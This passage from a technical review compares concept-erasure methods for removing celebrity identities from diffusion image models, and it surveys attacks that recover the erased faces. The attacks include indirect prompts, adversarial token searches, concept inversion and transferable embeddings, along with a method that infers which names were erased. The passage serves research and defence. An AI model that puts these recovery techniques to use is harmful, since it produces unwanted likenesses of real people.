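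SPEED's guarantee is limited, and its Acc_s still fell from 89.66% to 85.54% when it erased 100 people. The filter removes some retained concepts from the protected list. The constraint also covers only particular embeddings, but a real prompt has later tokens that carry a version of the name. The gain in speed is clearer, since SPEED takes about five seconds and MACE takes half an hour. Sun and colleagues object that SPEED's figure excludes the time needed to prepare the protected list.

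### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the weights

UCE, MACE and SPEED add a change to the weights, while Sun and colleagues multiply the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation that may include a reflection. They based this on a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving all the numbers in $W_K$ and $W_V$ hardly changed the cat. Rotating all the columns of each matrix together turned it into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They conclude that direction carries most of the meaning and that the angles between columns matter for image quality. An added change usually alters the columns' lengths, their directions and the angles between them, whereas a shared rotation alters only the directions.

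For a single concept, they look for the matrix $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert QWC_1-WC_*\rVert_F^2+\lVert QWC_0-WC_0\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{with } Q^\top Q=I$$

This is UCE's objective with a rotation in place of an arbitrary new matrix, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it also has an exact solution. In two dimensions a rotation would be useless, because turning Clinton's output by 90 degrees would turn Murray's by the same angle. But in hundreds of dimensions, a rotation can turn one plane and leave every direction perpendicular to it unchanged, so only the part of Murray's output that lies in that plane moves.

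With 100 people to erase, the individual targets conflict, so Sun and colleagues replace the first term with one that treats the erased names as a group. The new term pushes the space spanned by those names' outputs away from directions that have nothing in common with the anchors. Retained names still have to match one by one because they need finer control.

Their ablation suggests that this grouping matters more than the rotation. When both erased and retained names were matched one by one, the method reached an H_c of 91.70%, about the same as MACE and below SPEED. Grouping only the erased names raised it to 95.48%, while grouping the retained names as well gave 94.22%. But grouping leaves an erased name without a specific target, so the model may draw something between the old face and the anchor. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation for precise editing.

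### SELECT: a separate anchor for each person

The anchor "a person" is the same for everybody on the list. *SELECT* replaces it with an anchor from the same category as the erased concept that lacks its defining features, such as a dog for a cat. A language model proposes candidates, and two tests narrow them down.

The first test uses a second language model, BERT, to estimate how strongly each candidate predicts words associated with the target concept, and the method discards candidates with high scores. If the target is "blood", for example, an anchor that strongly suggests "red" and "wound" might lead the diffusion model to generate bloodstains again. The second test puts each remaining candidate into the target's usual prompts and selects the one that reads most naturally.

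Celebrities should need this least of the categories tested. To find out where erasure takes effect, *SELECT* moved one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much the target weakened. For celebrities, the most important of the 16 layers accounted for 72% of the total effect on average, compared with 26% for objects and 24% for artists' styles. Across seven kinds of anchor, 3.3% failed for celebrities, compared with 34.7% for styles.

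Those tests erased one concept at a time. When 100 people were erased, the choice of anchor did matter in SPEED, where individual anchors lowered Acc_e from 24.2% to 12.7% and Acc_s only from 89.3% to 88.7%. In MACE, individual anchors lowered Acc_e from an already low 2.49% to 1.57%, but they also lowered Acc_s from 79.02% to 76.88%.

*SELECT* also counted how often GCD placed the erased person among its top five names. For SPEED, this was 38.4% with "a person" and 27% with individual anchors, more than twice the top-1 figure. Many faces that pass the usual test therefore still resemble the erased person more than nearly everyone else on GCD's list. For MACE, the top-five figure was 4.58% with individual anchors.

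To protect the erased concept's closest neighbours, the method normally takes the other candidates that passed the first test and adds those that did best on the second to the retained list. The researchers didn't do this for celebrities, because some candidates were themselves on the list of people to erase. A more basic problem is that if the best anchor for one celebrity is another real person, the edit may only shift the unwanted attention to that person.

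### Two people in one picture

The benchmark of 200 celebrities asks for one person at a time. Someone might instead ask for "an image of Bill Clinton and Amanda Seyfried", in which case the edit should replace Clinton and leave her alone. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with three erased people: Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton. The table averages their three results:

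| Method | Erased person recognised | Retained person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 10.4% | 54.9% |
| ESD-u | 0.4% | 25.6% |
| UCE | 0.7% | 57.8% |
| MACE | 6.0% | 71.3% |
| GLoCE | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| NLCE | 0.4% | 94.7% |

MACE does much worse here than when the retained person appears alone, even though it had only one person to erase. Its first stage may be responsible. When the retained name follows the erased one, the retained name's embedding contains traces of the erased person, so it resembles the embeddings of the surrounding words that MACE edits.

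GLoCE and NLCE, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, confine the edit to part of the picture. GLoCE adds a low-rank adapter to the image features, with a gate that opens only where the erased person appears. NLCE works in three stages. The first multiplies $W_K$ and $W_V$ by

$$P_c=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_N P_F$$

$P_F$ picks out the directions that represent the erased name, and $P_N$ picks out those of its neighbours, which are similar concepts the model should keep. The $\beta$ term weakens the erased name's directions, and the $\gamma$ term restores what they share with the neighbours.

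In the second stage, the U-Net runs twice at each denoising step. The first run identifies which positions in the picture still attend to traces of the erased person, and the second run reduces that attention. The third stage sets the image features at the most affected positions to zero. With only the first stage, some of the person's identity still appeared in the images.

Shi and colleagues claim the best results for NLCE, but on celebrities it is nearly tied with GLoCE. Averaged over the three people, the harmonic mean was 97.0% for NLCE and 97.2% for GLoCE. NLCE did much better on dog breeds. After ten breeds were erased, a classifier still recognised them in 78% of GLoCE's images and 26.8% of NLCE's, and NLCE also preserved other breeds better.

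NLCE's last two stages run while the model generates a picture, so they aren't part of the weights. To erase several people, the software also has to detect which of them a prompt mentions before it applies the right edit. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out this extra code, which is why Li and colleagues call such methods fragile in open-source settings.

### Separating a person from faces in general

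*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* addresses the harm to other people more directly. Its method, CARE, builds on the earlier AdaVD, which records the value vector $t$ that a name produces in cross-attention and subtracts that direction during generation. But the vector for "Bill Clinton" encodes general features such as a face, eyes and skin as well as the features that distinguish Clinton, so subtracting all of it also removes features that Murray's portrait needs.

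CARE records the value vectors of a few other people, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then replaces the direction $t$ with

$$d=\Bigl(\frac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Bigr)^{-1}t$$

where $M$ is the number of people recorded. The matrix in brackets is large in directions that these people have in common, so its inverse shrinks those directions. If $v$ is a value vector in the current prompt, the method subtracts its component along $d$:

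$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The gate $\delta$ is near zero unless $v$ resembles the erased person's vector.

Suppose that the first of two numbers represents a face in general and the second represents Clinton's particular features. His vector is $(0.8,0.6)$, and the recorded people vary only in the first number, so that $\frac1M B^\top B$ has 1 in its first diagonal place and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma=0.2$, the new direction is $(0.8/1.2,\ 0.6/0.2)=(0.67,3)$, which points mostly towards what is particular to Clinton. With the gate fully open, the two methods give:

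| | Before | Subtracting $t$ | Subtracting $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.14) |
| Another person | (0.8, 0) | (0.29, −0.38) | (0.76, −0.17) |

The old direction removes Clinton's face along with his identity and badly damages the other person. The new one mostly removes his identity.

A very large $\gamma$ makes CARE identical to AdaVD, while a very small one protects so much that nothing is erased. When the researchers erased Bruce Lee with $\gamma=0.05$, the CLIP score for his name was 29.99, almost the same as the unedited model's 30.77. With $\gamma=0.2$, it was 17.19. The score rose to 22.88 when the recorded people were similar to Lee, because CARE then protected some of the features it was meant to remove.

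CARE usually changed other celebrities less than AdaVD did. When Marilyn Monroe was erased, the FID between pictures of Tom Cruise from before and after the erasure was 4.53 with CARE and 9.33 with AdaVD. When Melania Trump was erased, however, the FID for Anne Hathaway was slightly higher with CARE, at 6.85 compared with 6.52. These tests erased one person at a time and used CLIP score and FID instead of face recognition, so they are weaker evidence about identity than the GCD results. CARE acts only during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

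EraseSAE extends the idea of separating features to video models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In principle, an editor can then suppress the features specific to one person and keep those that all faces share. This works only to the extent that the autoencoder separates the two.

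## Inputs that bring an erased face back

Erasure methods mostly change how a model responds to a name, so a user can look for inputs that the edit didn't cover. The simplest is an ordinary sentence that describes the person without naming them. An attacker can also let a program search for unusual strings of words that produce the face, or skip words and search for an embedding. Stronger inputs usually recover more faces, but they also require more access:

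| Input | What the attacker needs to find it | What the model has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Description, film role or nickname | General knowledge | Text |
| Adversarial prompt | The erased model's weights, or sometimes only the text encoder | Text |
| Embedding found on the erased model | The erased model's weights and photographs of the person | An embedding |
| Transferable embedding | The original model's weights and photographs of the person | An embedding |

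A website with a text box accepts only the first two kinds of input. To enter an embedding, an attacker normally needs a copy of the model on their own computer.

### Descriptions that avoid the name

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, tested one indirect description for each of five celebrities. They described Jennifer Lawrence, Tom Cruise and Leonardo DiCaprio by film roles, Elon Musk by his companies and Mariah Carey by an honorary title. The table shows how often the GCD classifier recognised the person:

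| Person described | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Ablating Concepts | MACE | RealEra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Lawrence | 82.05% | 1.54% | 0% | 48.19% | 25.95% | 11.57% |
| Elon Musk | 43.16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tom Cruise | 20.74% | 0% | 0% | 4.97% | 5.11% | 5.05% |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 1.03% | 0% | 0% | 0.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Mariah Carey | 0.71% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.20% | 0% |

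The descriptions of DiCaprio and Carey rarely produced a recognisable face even before erasure, so their low scores afterwards are little evidence that erasure worked. Leakage is clearest for Lawrence. After Ablating Concepts or MACE, prompts with her name produced a recognisable face in at most 0.5% of images, but prompts with her film role still produced one in about half of images after Ablating Concepts and a quarter after MACE. Captions of film stills probably link her face to the character's name even when they don't mention the actress, and an edit to her own name can leave that link in place.

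Every method erased Musk's face, although the description didn't name him. Perhaps the description's embedding is close enough to that of his name for the edit to affect both, but the test can't confirm this.

ESD and UCE leaked least, but they also made other celebrities less recognisable. With Lawrence erased, GCD recognised retained celebrities in 49.64% of ESD's images and 76.81% of UCE's, compared with 95.54% for MACE and 97.36% for the unedited model. Some of the low leakage may therefore come from a general loss of likeness. RealEra redirects both the name's embedding and slightly altered copies of it. Its leakage for Lawrence was less than half of MACE's, but recognition of retained celebrities fell to 92.14%.

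Attacks alter the embedding because a concept seems to occupy a region of the embedding space, not a single point. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearn in Context* by adding random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a church. An object classifier listed "church" among its top five answers for 100% of the unedited model's images without noise, 91% at a noise ratio of 0.3, 54% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.8. An edit aimed at one exact phrase may therefore miss many nearby inputs.

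They also erased ten celebrities and varied the rest of the prompt, from the bare name to scenes with other people. ESD and two related methods erased the faces best when the prompt was just the name, and less well when it described a fuller scene. A noise-based attack, which kept the name in the prompt, exposed more of the erased faces. A vision-language model rated how closely each image resembled the person, and they converted the ratings to percentages. For a fine-tuning method called AP, the average was 13.55% without the attack and 39.63% with it, on a smaller set of prompts. For UCE, it was only 2.00% with the attack.

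All of these celebrity prompts included the name. Pham, Truong and colleagues tested only one description without a name, and it was of Mario, the video game character. The evidence on indirect descriptions of real faces therefore comes largely from five prompts, only two or three of which are informative.

### Prompts found by search

A discrete adversarial prompt is made of ordinary tokens, but a program chooses them for their effect on the model, so the prompt often reads as nonsense. Two attacks of this kind appear in many studies. UnlearnDiff uses the erased model's weights to calculate which tokens would make the concept more likely. Ring-A-Bell averages the difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without the concept, then searches for tokens that reproduce it.

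*Erased but Exploitable* (2026) classifies Ring-A-Bell as a black-box attack, even though the attack needs the model's text encoder. This requirement is easy to meet for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the encoder is public and methods such as ESD, UCE and MACE leave it unchanged. Editing the encoder, as Farashah and colleagues do, would make the public copy less useful to the attacker.

*Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested both attacks on models edited with UCE, ESD, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not. Both attacks scored 0% for Barack Obama on all four models but did much better on dogs. The table averages the results for three of the models, leaving out Forget-Me-Not. Even without an attack, the Forget-Me-Not model still drew dogs in 65% of images and English Springers, a breed of spaniel, in 69%.

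| Erased concept | No attack | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| English Springer | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Barack Obama | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A search for a prompt that produces a dog can succeed in many ways. Breed names, "puppy" and words for things that often appear near dogs may all help, and the detector accepts any dog. A search for Obama has to produce his particular face. The tokens most closely tied to him are those of his name, which the edit has suppressed, and other relevant tokens, such as "president" or "suit", fit many other men. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to recover Obama to tokens being discrete. A prompt can only combine entries from a fixed vocabulary, while the embedding that best represents one person's face may lie between those entries.

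Still, a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{46}$ possible ten-token prompts. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECORD, a search program that changes one token at a time and keeps a change only if it moves the erased model's noise predictions closer to those the original model makes for the concept. RECORD needs the weights of both models. Success depended heavily on the search method. After ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiff succeeded in 5.4% of images and RECORD in 64.0%. For parachutes, the figures were 2.4% and 44.6%.

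They didn't test any people. But Van Gogh's style had seemed almost immune to prompts in Han and colleagues' tests, so the zeros for Obama may also reflect a weak search.

*ReLAPSe* (2026) trains a language model to write adversarial prompts, rewarding it when a prompt helps the erased model predict noise more accurately than it could without one. The paper reports that this recovers "fine-grained identities" and that the prompts transfer between models edited with different methods.

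The older attacks also sometimes succeed on people. UnlearnDiff, a white-box attack, never recovered Obama, but it succeeded on 38% of images after Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities with GLoCE. GLoCE works through a gated adapter, so the erasure method may explain much of the difference. By contrast, *TINA+* (2026) reports that all five text-based attacks had low success on Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert after erasure with STEREO, a method hardened against adversarial inputs. An attack that started from a photograph still recovered recognisable faces.

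### Searching for an embedding instead

Concept inversion, the attack by Pham, Marshall and colleagues, is not limited to words already in the model's vocabulary. It adapts textual inversion, a technique for teaching an image model a new word from a few pictures. The attacker puts a placeholder word in the prompt, gives the erased model noisy versions of the person's photographs, and adjusts the placeholder's embedding until the model predicts the noise as well as possible. The attack uses the model's ordinary training loss, but changes only the embedding and leaves the model's weights fixed.

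They tested the attack on Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, with 500 images of each person for every condition. GCD recognised them in 90.9% of the unedited model's images. The averages after erasure were:

| Erasure method | Prompt with the name | Prompt with the learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
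| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |

The attack reached these high rates even against a strong edit. For celebrities, the researchers ran UCE without the term that protects other concepts, so nothing limited the erasure. It's less clear which version of ESD they attacked, because the main text names ESD-x and the appendix names ESD-u.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues conclude that the methods probably work as a kind of "input filtering". The edited model no longer responds to the name as before, but it can still draw the face from another input. The two-dimensional example of UCE did not show whether a single input could do this in all of a real model's cross-attention layers at once. For Pitt and Jolie, a single input evidently can, at least well enough for GCD to recognize their faces.

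The attack failed in a few cases involving artistic styles, but the edited models that resisted it also produced poor images for prompts unrelated to the erased style.

### An embedding that works on unseen models

An embedding found on one erased model often fails on another. Han and colleagues used concept inversion to find an embedding for Obama on the Forget-Me-Not model. It restored his face in 56% of that model's images and 47% of those from Ablating Concepts, but in only 5% of those from ESD and none from UCE. An embedding found on the Ablating Concepts model restored his face in 41% of that model's images, 10% of those from UCE, and none from Forget-Me-Not or ESD.

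Searching on the original model doesn't solve this by itself, because the embedding it finds is probably close to that of the person's name, in the region most erasure methods target. Han and colleagues therefore alternate between searching and erasing. They find an embedding on the original model, edit their copy so that the embedding produces only a neutral image, and search again. Over many rounds, the search moves into less obvious regions that other erasure methods are likely to have missed.

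For Obama, this raised the average across the four erased models to 55.5%, compared with 27.0% and 12.8% for the two embeddings from concept inversion. They then attacked five more people. Without the attack, GCD recognised each of the six in at most 3% of images from the erased models. With it, the rates were:

| Person | UCE | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | Ablating Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 90.0% | 97.0% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
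| Angelina Jolie | 93.5% | 85.0% | 70.5% | 99.0% |
| Emma Watson | 56.5% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Hillary Clinton | 49.0% | 37.0% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Tom Cruise | 65.5% | 28.5% | 23.0% | 70.5% |
| Barack Obama | 39.0% | 32.0% | 81.0% | 70.0% |

Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the usual test cases, were the easiest to recover overall, so studies that use only these two may overstate how well an attack works on other people.

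Pitt's rate for ESD is also far above the 61.2% that concept inversion achieved with full access to an erased model. The gap doesn't show that access is a disadvantage, because the two groups ran ESD separately and may have used different photographs. The newer search also yields a series of candidate embeddings, only some of which transfer, and an attacker who picks the best one by trying them on the erased model has some access to that model. Han and colleagues call their attack black-box because the search never uses the erased model's weights, but that model still has to accept an embedding as input.

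### Was the face still in the model?

Textual inversion can make a model generate subjects that were not in its training data, so the face in a recovered image may come from the attacker's photographs rather than from anything left after the erasure. The learned embedding is large enough to encode a face, since it has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ArcFace uses only 512 to tell people apart.

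Pham, Marshall and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two control experiments with unedited models. In one, they applied textual inversion to four film characters. Two of them, Sonic and Miles Morales, appear many times in LAION-5B, a large collection of web images related to the model's training data. The researchers found few or no pictures of the other two, Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, and Spider-Man 2099 first appeared in a film released after the collection. Textual inversion worked much worse for these two.

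The other control used two small models trained on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. Textual inversion reproduced zeros less well on the model trained without them.

These experiments are good evidence that the search can't make a model draw just anything, and that it works better when the model was trained on the subject. But the results are sample images without scores, and none shows a real person's face. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of faces, so it might put together a stranger's face from familiar features much more easily than a model trained only on the digits 1 to 9 could draw a zero.

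A better control would run the same search on the same erased models, but with photographs of people who were never in the training data, and score the results with ArcFace. If the models reproduced these strangers' faces as clearly as Pitt's, concept inversion would reveal little about what erasure leaves in the weights. Neither Pham, Marshall and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report such a test.

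Pham, Marshall and colleagues also took embeddings learned on erased models and entered them into the original model, which drew the erased concept. In their example, this was Van Gogh's style. They take this as further evidence that erasure only moves a concept to a different input. However, an embedding that described something new might also work in both models, because their weights are similar. Beerens and colleagues found embeddings that restored an erased concept near every random starting point they tried, which fits a very flexible search better than a concept that has moved to one new place.

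The weakest inputs give cleaner evidence that a model still holds an erased face. After Ablating Concepts and MACE, a prompt using Lawrence's film role brought back her face. The prompt contained no photograph and no embedding fitted to one, so the likeness must have come from the model's weights. The same prompt almost never worked after ESD or UCE. For those two methods, the case for retrieval depends more on concept inversion, which leaves open the objection that the input supplied the likeness.

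The person depicted may care little whether the erased model still contained their face. An attacker who can supply a convincing face from a few photographs can use the model to produce unwanted images of them either way.

### Identifying the erased names

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows whom the developer erased. Developers may keep the names secret, particularly if people asked for removal to protect their privacy. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can often work out the erased concepts by comparing the edited weights with the public originals. The paper's method, TRACER, generates no images. The attacker needs both sets of weights and a list of candidate words that includes the erased ones, but doesn't need to know which erasure method the developer used.

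The two-dimensional example of UCE shows why this is possible. Subtracting the old matrix from the edited one gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-0.927&0.890\\0.927&-0.890\end{pmatrix}$$

For a candidate embedding $x$ of length 1, the share of the edit that lies in its direction is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. This share is 52% for the erased name, but only 3% and 1% for the two retained names. The anchor, however, scores 48%, so this simple measure would wrongly implicate "a person" as well.

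TRACER refines this approach by combining the changes from many matrices and giving less weight to directions that most words on the list share, which should also count against generic words. It then selects the candidate that explains most of the edit, looks for the one that best explains the remainder, and so on. It stops when the remaining candidates no longer stand out clearly, and the number selected by then is an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased.

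Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER found every erased object and added no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER met this standard for every model they had edited with UCE to erase up to 20 objects or with MACE to erase up to ten. It also succeeded for 94% of the models they had edited with ESD to erase five objects. Results for artists' styles were similar. STEREO protects models against adversarial inputs, but TRACER still identified the erased objects every time in tests with one and three objects.

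The evaluation excluded faces. In preliminary checks, the methods that suppressed people's identities also damaged other content, so the weight changes no longer reflected only the intended targets. It is therefore still unknown whether an outsider could identify the erased people from the weights.

Anyone can compile a list of famous people to use as candidates in such a search, but many of them share a first name or surname, which could make the search harder. TRACER can build phrases from single words when the full phrase isn't on its list, but it sometimes returns only part of the phrase. It might return "Clinton", for example, without establishing which Clinton.

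An outsider without the weights could try to identify what was erased by comparing the original and edited models' images of each candidate. In tests on ESD, this found the erased object in 82% of cases when there was one, but only 16.2% of the erased objects when there were five. Erased celebrities would probably be harder to identify, because ESD also makes many people it wasn't meant to erase unrecognisable, and they would look like targets too. More precise erasure would reduce this confusion, which might make it easier to find out who had asked for protection.

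## Erasure trained against adversarial inputs

A developer can attack an edited model before releasing it. If a search finds an input that still produces the erased face, the developer can erase that input too and search again. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers had already used to make image classifiers harder to fool. It treats erasure as a game in which an attacker chooses the input and a defender changes the weights:

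$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{c'\in\mathcal C}\ R(\theta,c')$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and $R(\theta,c')$ is how often a model with weights $\theta$ draws the erased person when given the input $c'$. Suppose the model draws the person in 90% of images when prompted with their name, 40% when prompted with a film role and 30% when prompted with a string of nonsense. An ordinary edit might reduce the rate for the name to zero, but the maximum of $R$ over $\mathcal C$ would still be 40%, so the next round has to target the film role.

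Nobody can calculate $R$ for every input, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give each player a loss that a computer can minimise. Their method is called AdvUnlearn. The attacker looks for the input that minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}(c')=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

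where $c$ is the person's name and $\theta^*$ are the original weights. This loss is small if the edited model responds to $c'$ as the original model responded to the name. The defender then changes the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,r)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the loss from Erased Stable Diffusion, with the attacker's input in place of the name. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the model's response to a set of harmless prompts $r$ close to the original model's response.

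### Where each method applies the idea

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small "eraser" module after each cross-attention layer. The erasers have 0.37% as many parameters in total as the U-Net. They are trained on ESD's target, while the attacker learns extra embeddings that follow the erased concept in the prompt and make the model generate it again. Another loss penalises changes the erasers make outside the image regions that attend to the concept. Because the erasers are separate modules, someone running the model could probably remove them.

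RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applies the loop to UCE's closed-form edit. After each edit it looks for the embedding $c'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

where the sum covers the key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers. The first term is small if $c'$ gives the edited model the same keys and values that the name gave the original. This problem has an exact solution, so no gradual search is necessary. UCE's formula then redirects $c'$ as well, and the next round begins. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

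In the two-dimensional example of UCE, the erased name originally gave the output $(1,0)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, RECE's search finds the input $(-0.10,1.00)$, for which the edited matrix returns $(0.88,0.02)$, close to the original output. But this input is also very close to the anchor's embedding, $(0,1)$, so erasing it would change what the model draws for "a person". Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the input found can lie farther from those of other concepts, but erasing it can still change them. The $\lambda$ term is meant to reduce this risk. Gong, Chen and colleagues proved that erasing an embedding of length zero would leave other concepts unchanged, so they favour short embeddings.

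AdvUnlearn applies the adversarial training loop to the text encoder. The edited encoder also works in other models that use the same kind of encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

STEREO searches for embeddings that restore an erased concept before it performs the final erasure, as Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) explain in *SuMa*. It uses concept inversion to find one such embedding, erases it, and searches the edited model again. After several rounds, it returns to the original model and erases all the embeddings together. Their own method, SuMa, collects embeddings in a similar way, but while STEREO pushes the model away from them, SuMa maps them to a nearby, more general concept. For example, after SuMa erased Elon Musk, the model drew an unspecified person.

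TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, also changes only the text encoder, but trains it against a discriminator instead of searching for attacks. The discriminator is a small network that uses the embedding of each token to classify the prompt as either one that named the erased person or a matching anchor prompt. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator fail, while another loss keeps the embeddings of anchor prompts close to the original ones. If the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt become indistinguishable, they give the U-Net no information about whose face to draw. Training takes about 5 seconds, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

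Farashah and colleagues proved a bound that motivates this design:

$$R_{\text{name}}\le R_{\text{anchor}}+\tfrac12\,d$$

$R_{\text{name}}$ and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ are the probabilities that the face appears for prompts with the name and for anchor prompts. $d$ is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a sufficiently broad class can find between the two kinds of prompt. Suppose anchor prompts never produce the face, and the best classifier outputs "named" for 53% of prompts with the name and 50% of those without. Then $d=0.06$, and the face appears for at most 3% of prompts with the name. The bound holds for the distribution of prompts used to measure $d$, but it doesn't cover a very different input that an attacker has searched for.

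Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single word may lie far from the centre of its concept. When they erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's response to "naked" changed considerably, but its response to "sexual" and "erotic" changed little. For a celebrity, the equivalent related terms might be film roles and nicknames. Their method, AEGIS, therefore searches for an embedding near the centre of the concept and uses it to calculate ESD's target. It also trains on adversarial prompts.

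### Results for celebrities

Farashah and colleagues erased one, five and ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With TEA, GCD recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of images in all three tests, and at least 96.8% of the images contained a detectable face. With AdvUnlearn, only 70.8% of images contained a face after one person was erased, and 82.8% after five were. With DES, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, 75.2% contained a face after ten people were erased. Some of the apparent erasure by AdvUnlearn and DES therefore comes from images without a face.

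They then attacked the models with ten people erased:

| Method | UnlearnDiff (50 images) | Ring-A-Bell (250 images) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| UCE | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| DES | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| TEA | 4.0% | 0.8% |

All three methods that edit the text encoder did far better than ESD and UCE. The ranking among the three means little, because 4% and 6% of 50 images differ by only one image, and GCD's mistakes could account for that. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected all eight images that GCD had counted as successes when three prompt searches attacked their edited model. None resembled Taylor Swift, the person they had erased.

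A bigger limitation is that UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell both search for text. Farashah and colleagues didn't try concept inversion, which is usually stronger. Nguyen, Tran and Pham did try it, on David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. The table gives the average share of images in which GCD recognised the erased person, together with the FID for ordinary captions:

| Method | Concept inversion | UnlearnDiff | FID (lower is better) |
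|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91% | 86% | 17.04 |
| MACE | 89% | 65% | 16.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 77% | 52% | 17.53 |
| STEREO | 2% | 3% | 26.33 |
| SuMa | 9% | 18% | 17.94 |

AdvUnlearn offered little protection against concept inversion. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which covers prompts similar to those that UnlearnDiff finds but not the wider range of embeddings that concept inversion can use. UnlearnDiff also succeeded against AdvUnlearn 52% of the time, compared with 6% in the tests by Farashah and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiff on objects and styles, and they suggest that faces are harder because the features that distinguish them are subtle.

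That doesn't explain why the other group got a much better result on faces with the same classifier. The two groups erased different people, and Farashah and colleagues erased ten at once. They also found that AdvUnlearn often failed to generate a face, which would make any attack look less successful. AdvUnlearn's robustness for identities will remain uncertain until somebody repeats both tests in one set-up.

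STEREO's result has better support. Xiang and colleagues used STEREO to erase Taylor Swift from a model, and six attacks based on prompts or embeddings, including concept inversion, all scored 0%. An attack that started from an image still scored 94%. When the same model was edited with ESD instead, UnlearnDiff scored 98% and concept inversion scored 76%.

How a method edits the weights may matter as much as which inputs it covers. Nguyen and colleagues tested SuMa on Elon Musk with two other erasure methods as its base. With ESD, concept inversion succeeded in 7% of images and UnlearnDiff in 5%. With UCE, which changes only the keys and values in cross-attention, they succeeded in 49% and 57%. The test covered only one person, but it casts some doubt on whether a closed-form edit like RECE's can protect an identity well, however many inputs it erases.

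### Nudity, styles and objects

For several of these methods, the evidence of robustness comes from concepts other than celebrities' identities. Gong, Chen and colleagues tested RECE on nudity, artists' styles and objects, and Huang and colleagues tested Receler on ten classes of object and on inappropriate content. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn on nudity, styles and objects. The main results for AEGIS concern nudity and Van Gogh's style. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compares STEREO, AdvUnlearn and RECE on nudity, Van Gogh's style and objects such as garbage trucks.

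Training against adversarial inputs often makes erasure much more robust. After ESD erased nudity, UnlearnDiff succeeded in 76.05% of cases. Adding AEGIS's improved target reduced this to 26.06%, and combining that target with adversarial training reduced it to 5.63%. But here too, attacks using continuous embeddings did better than attacks using text. Across nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, UnlearnDiff succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 2% to 21% of cases, while concept inversion succeeded in 24% to 48%.

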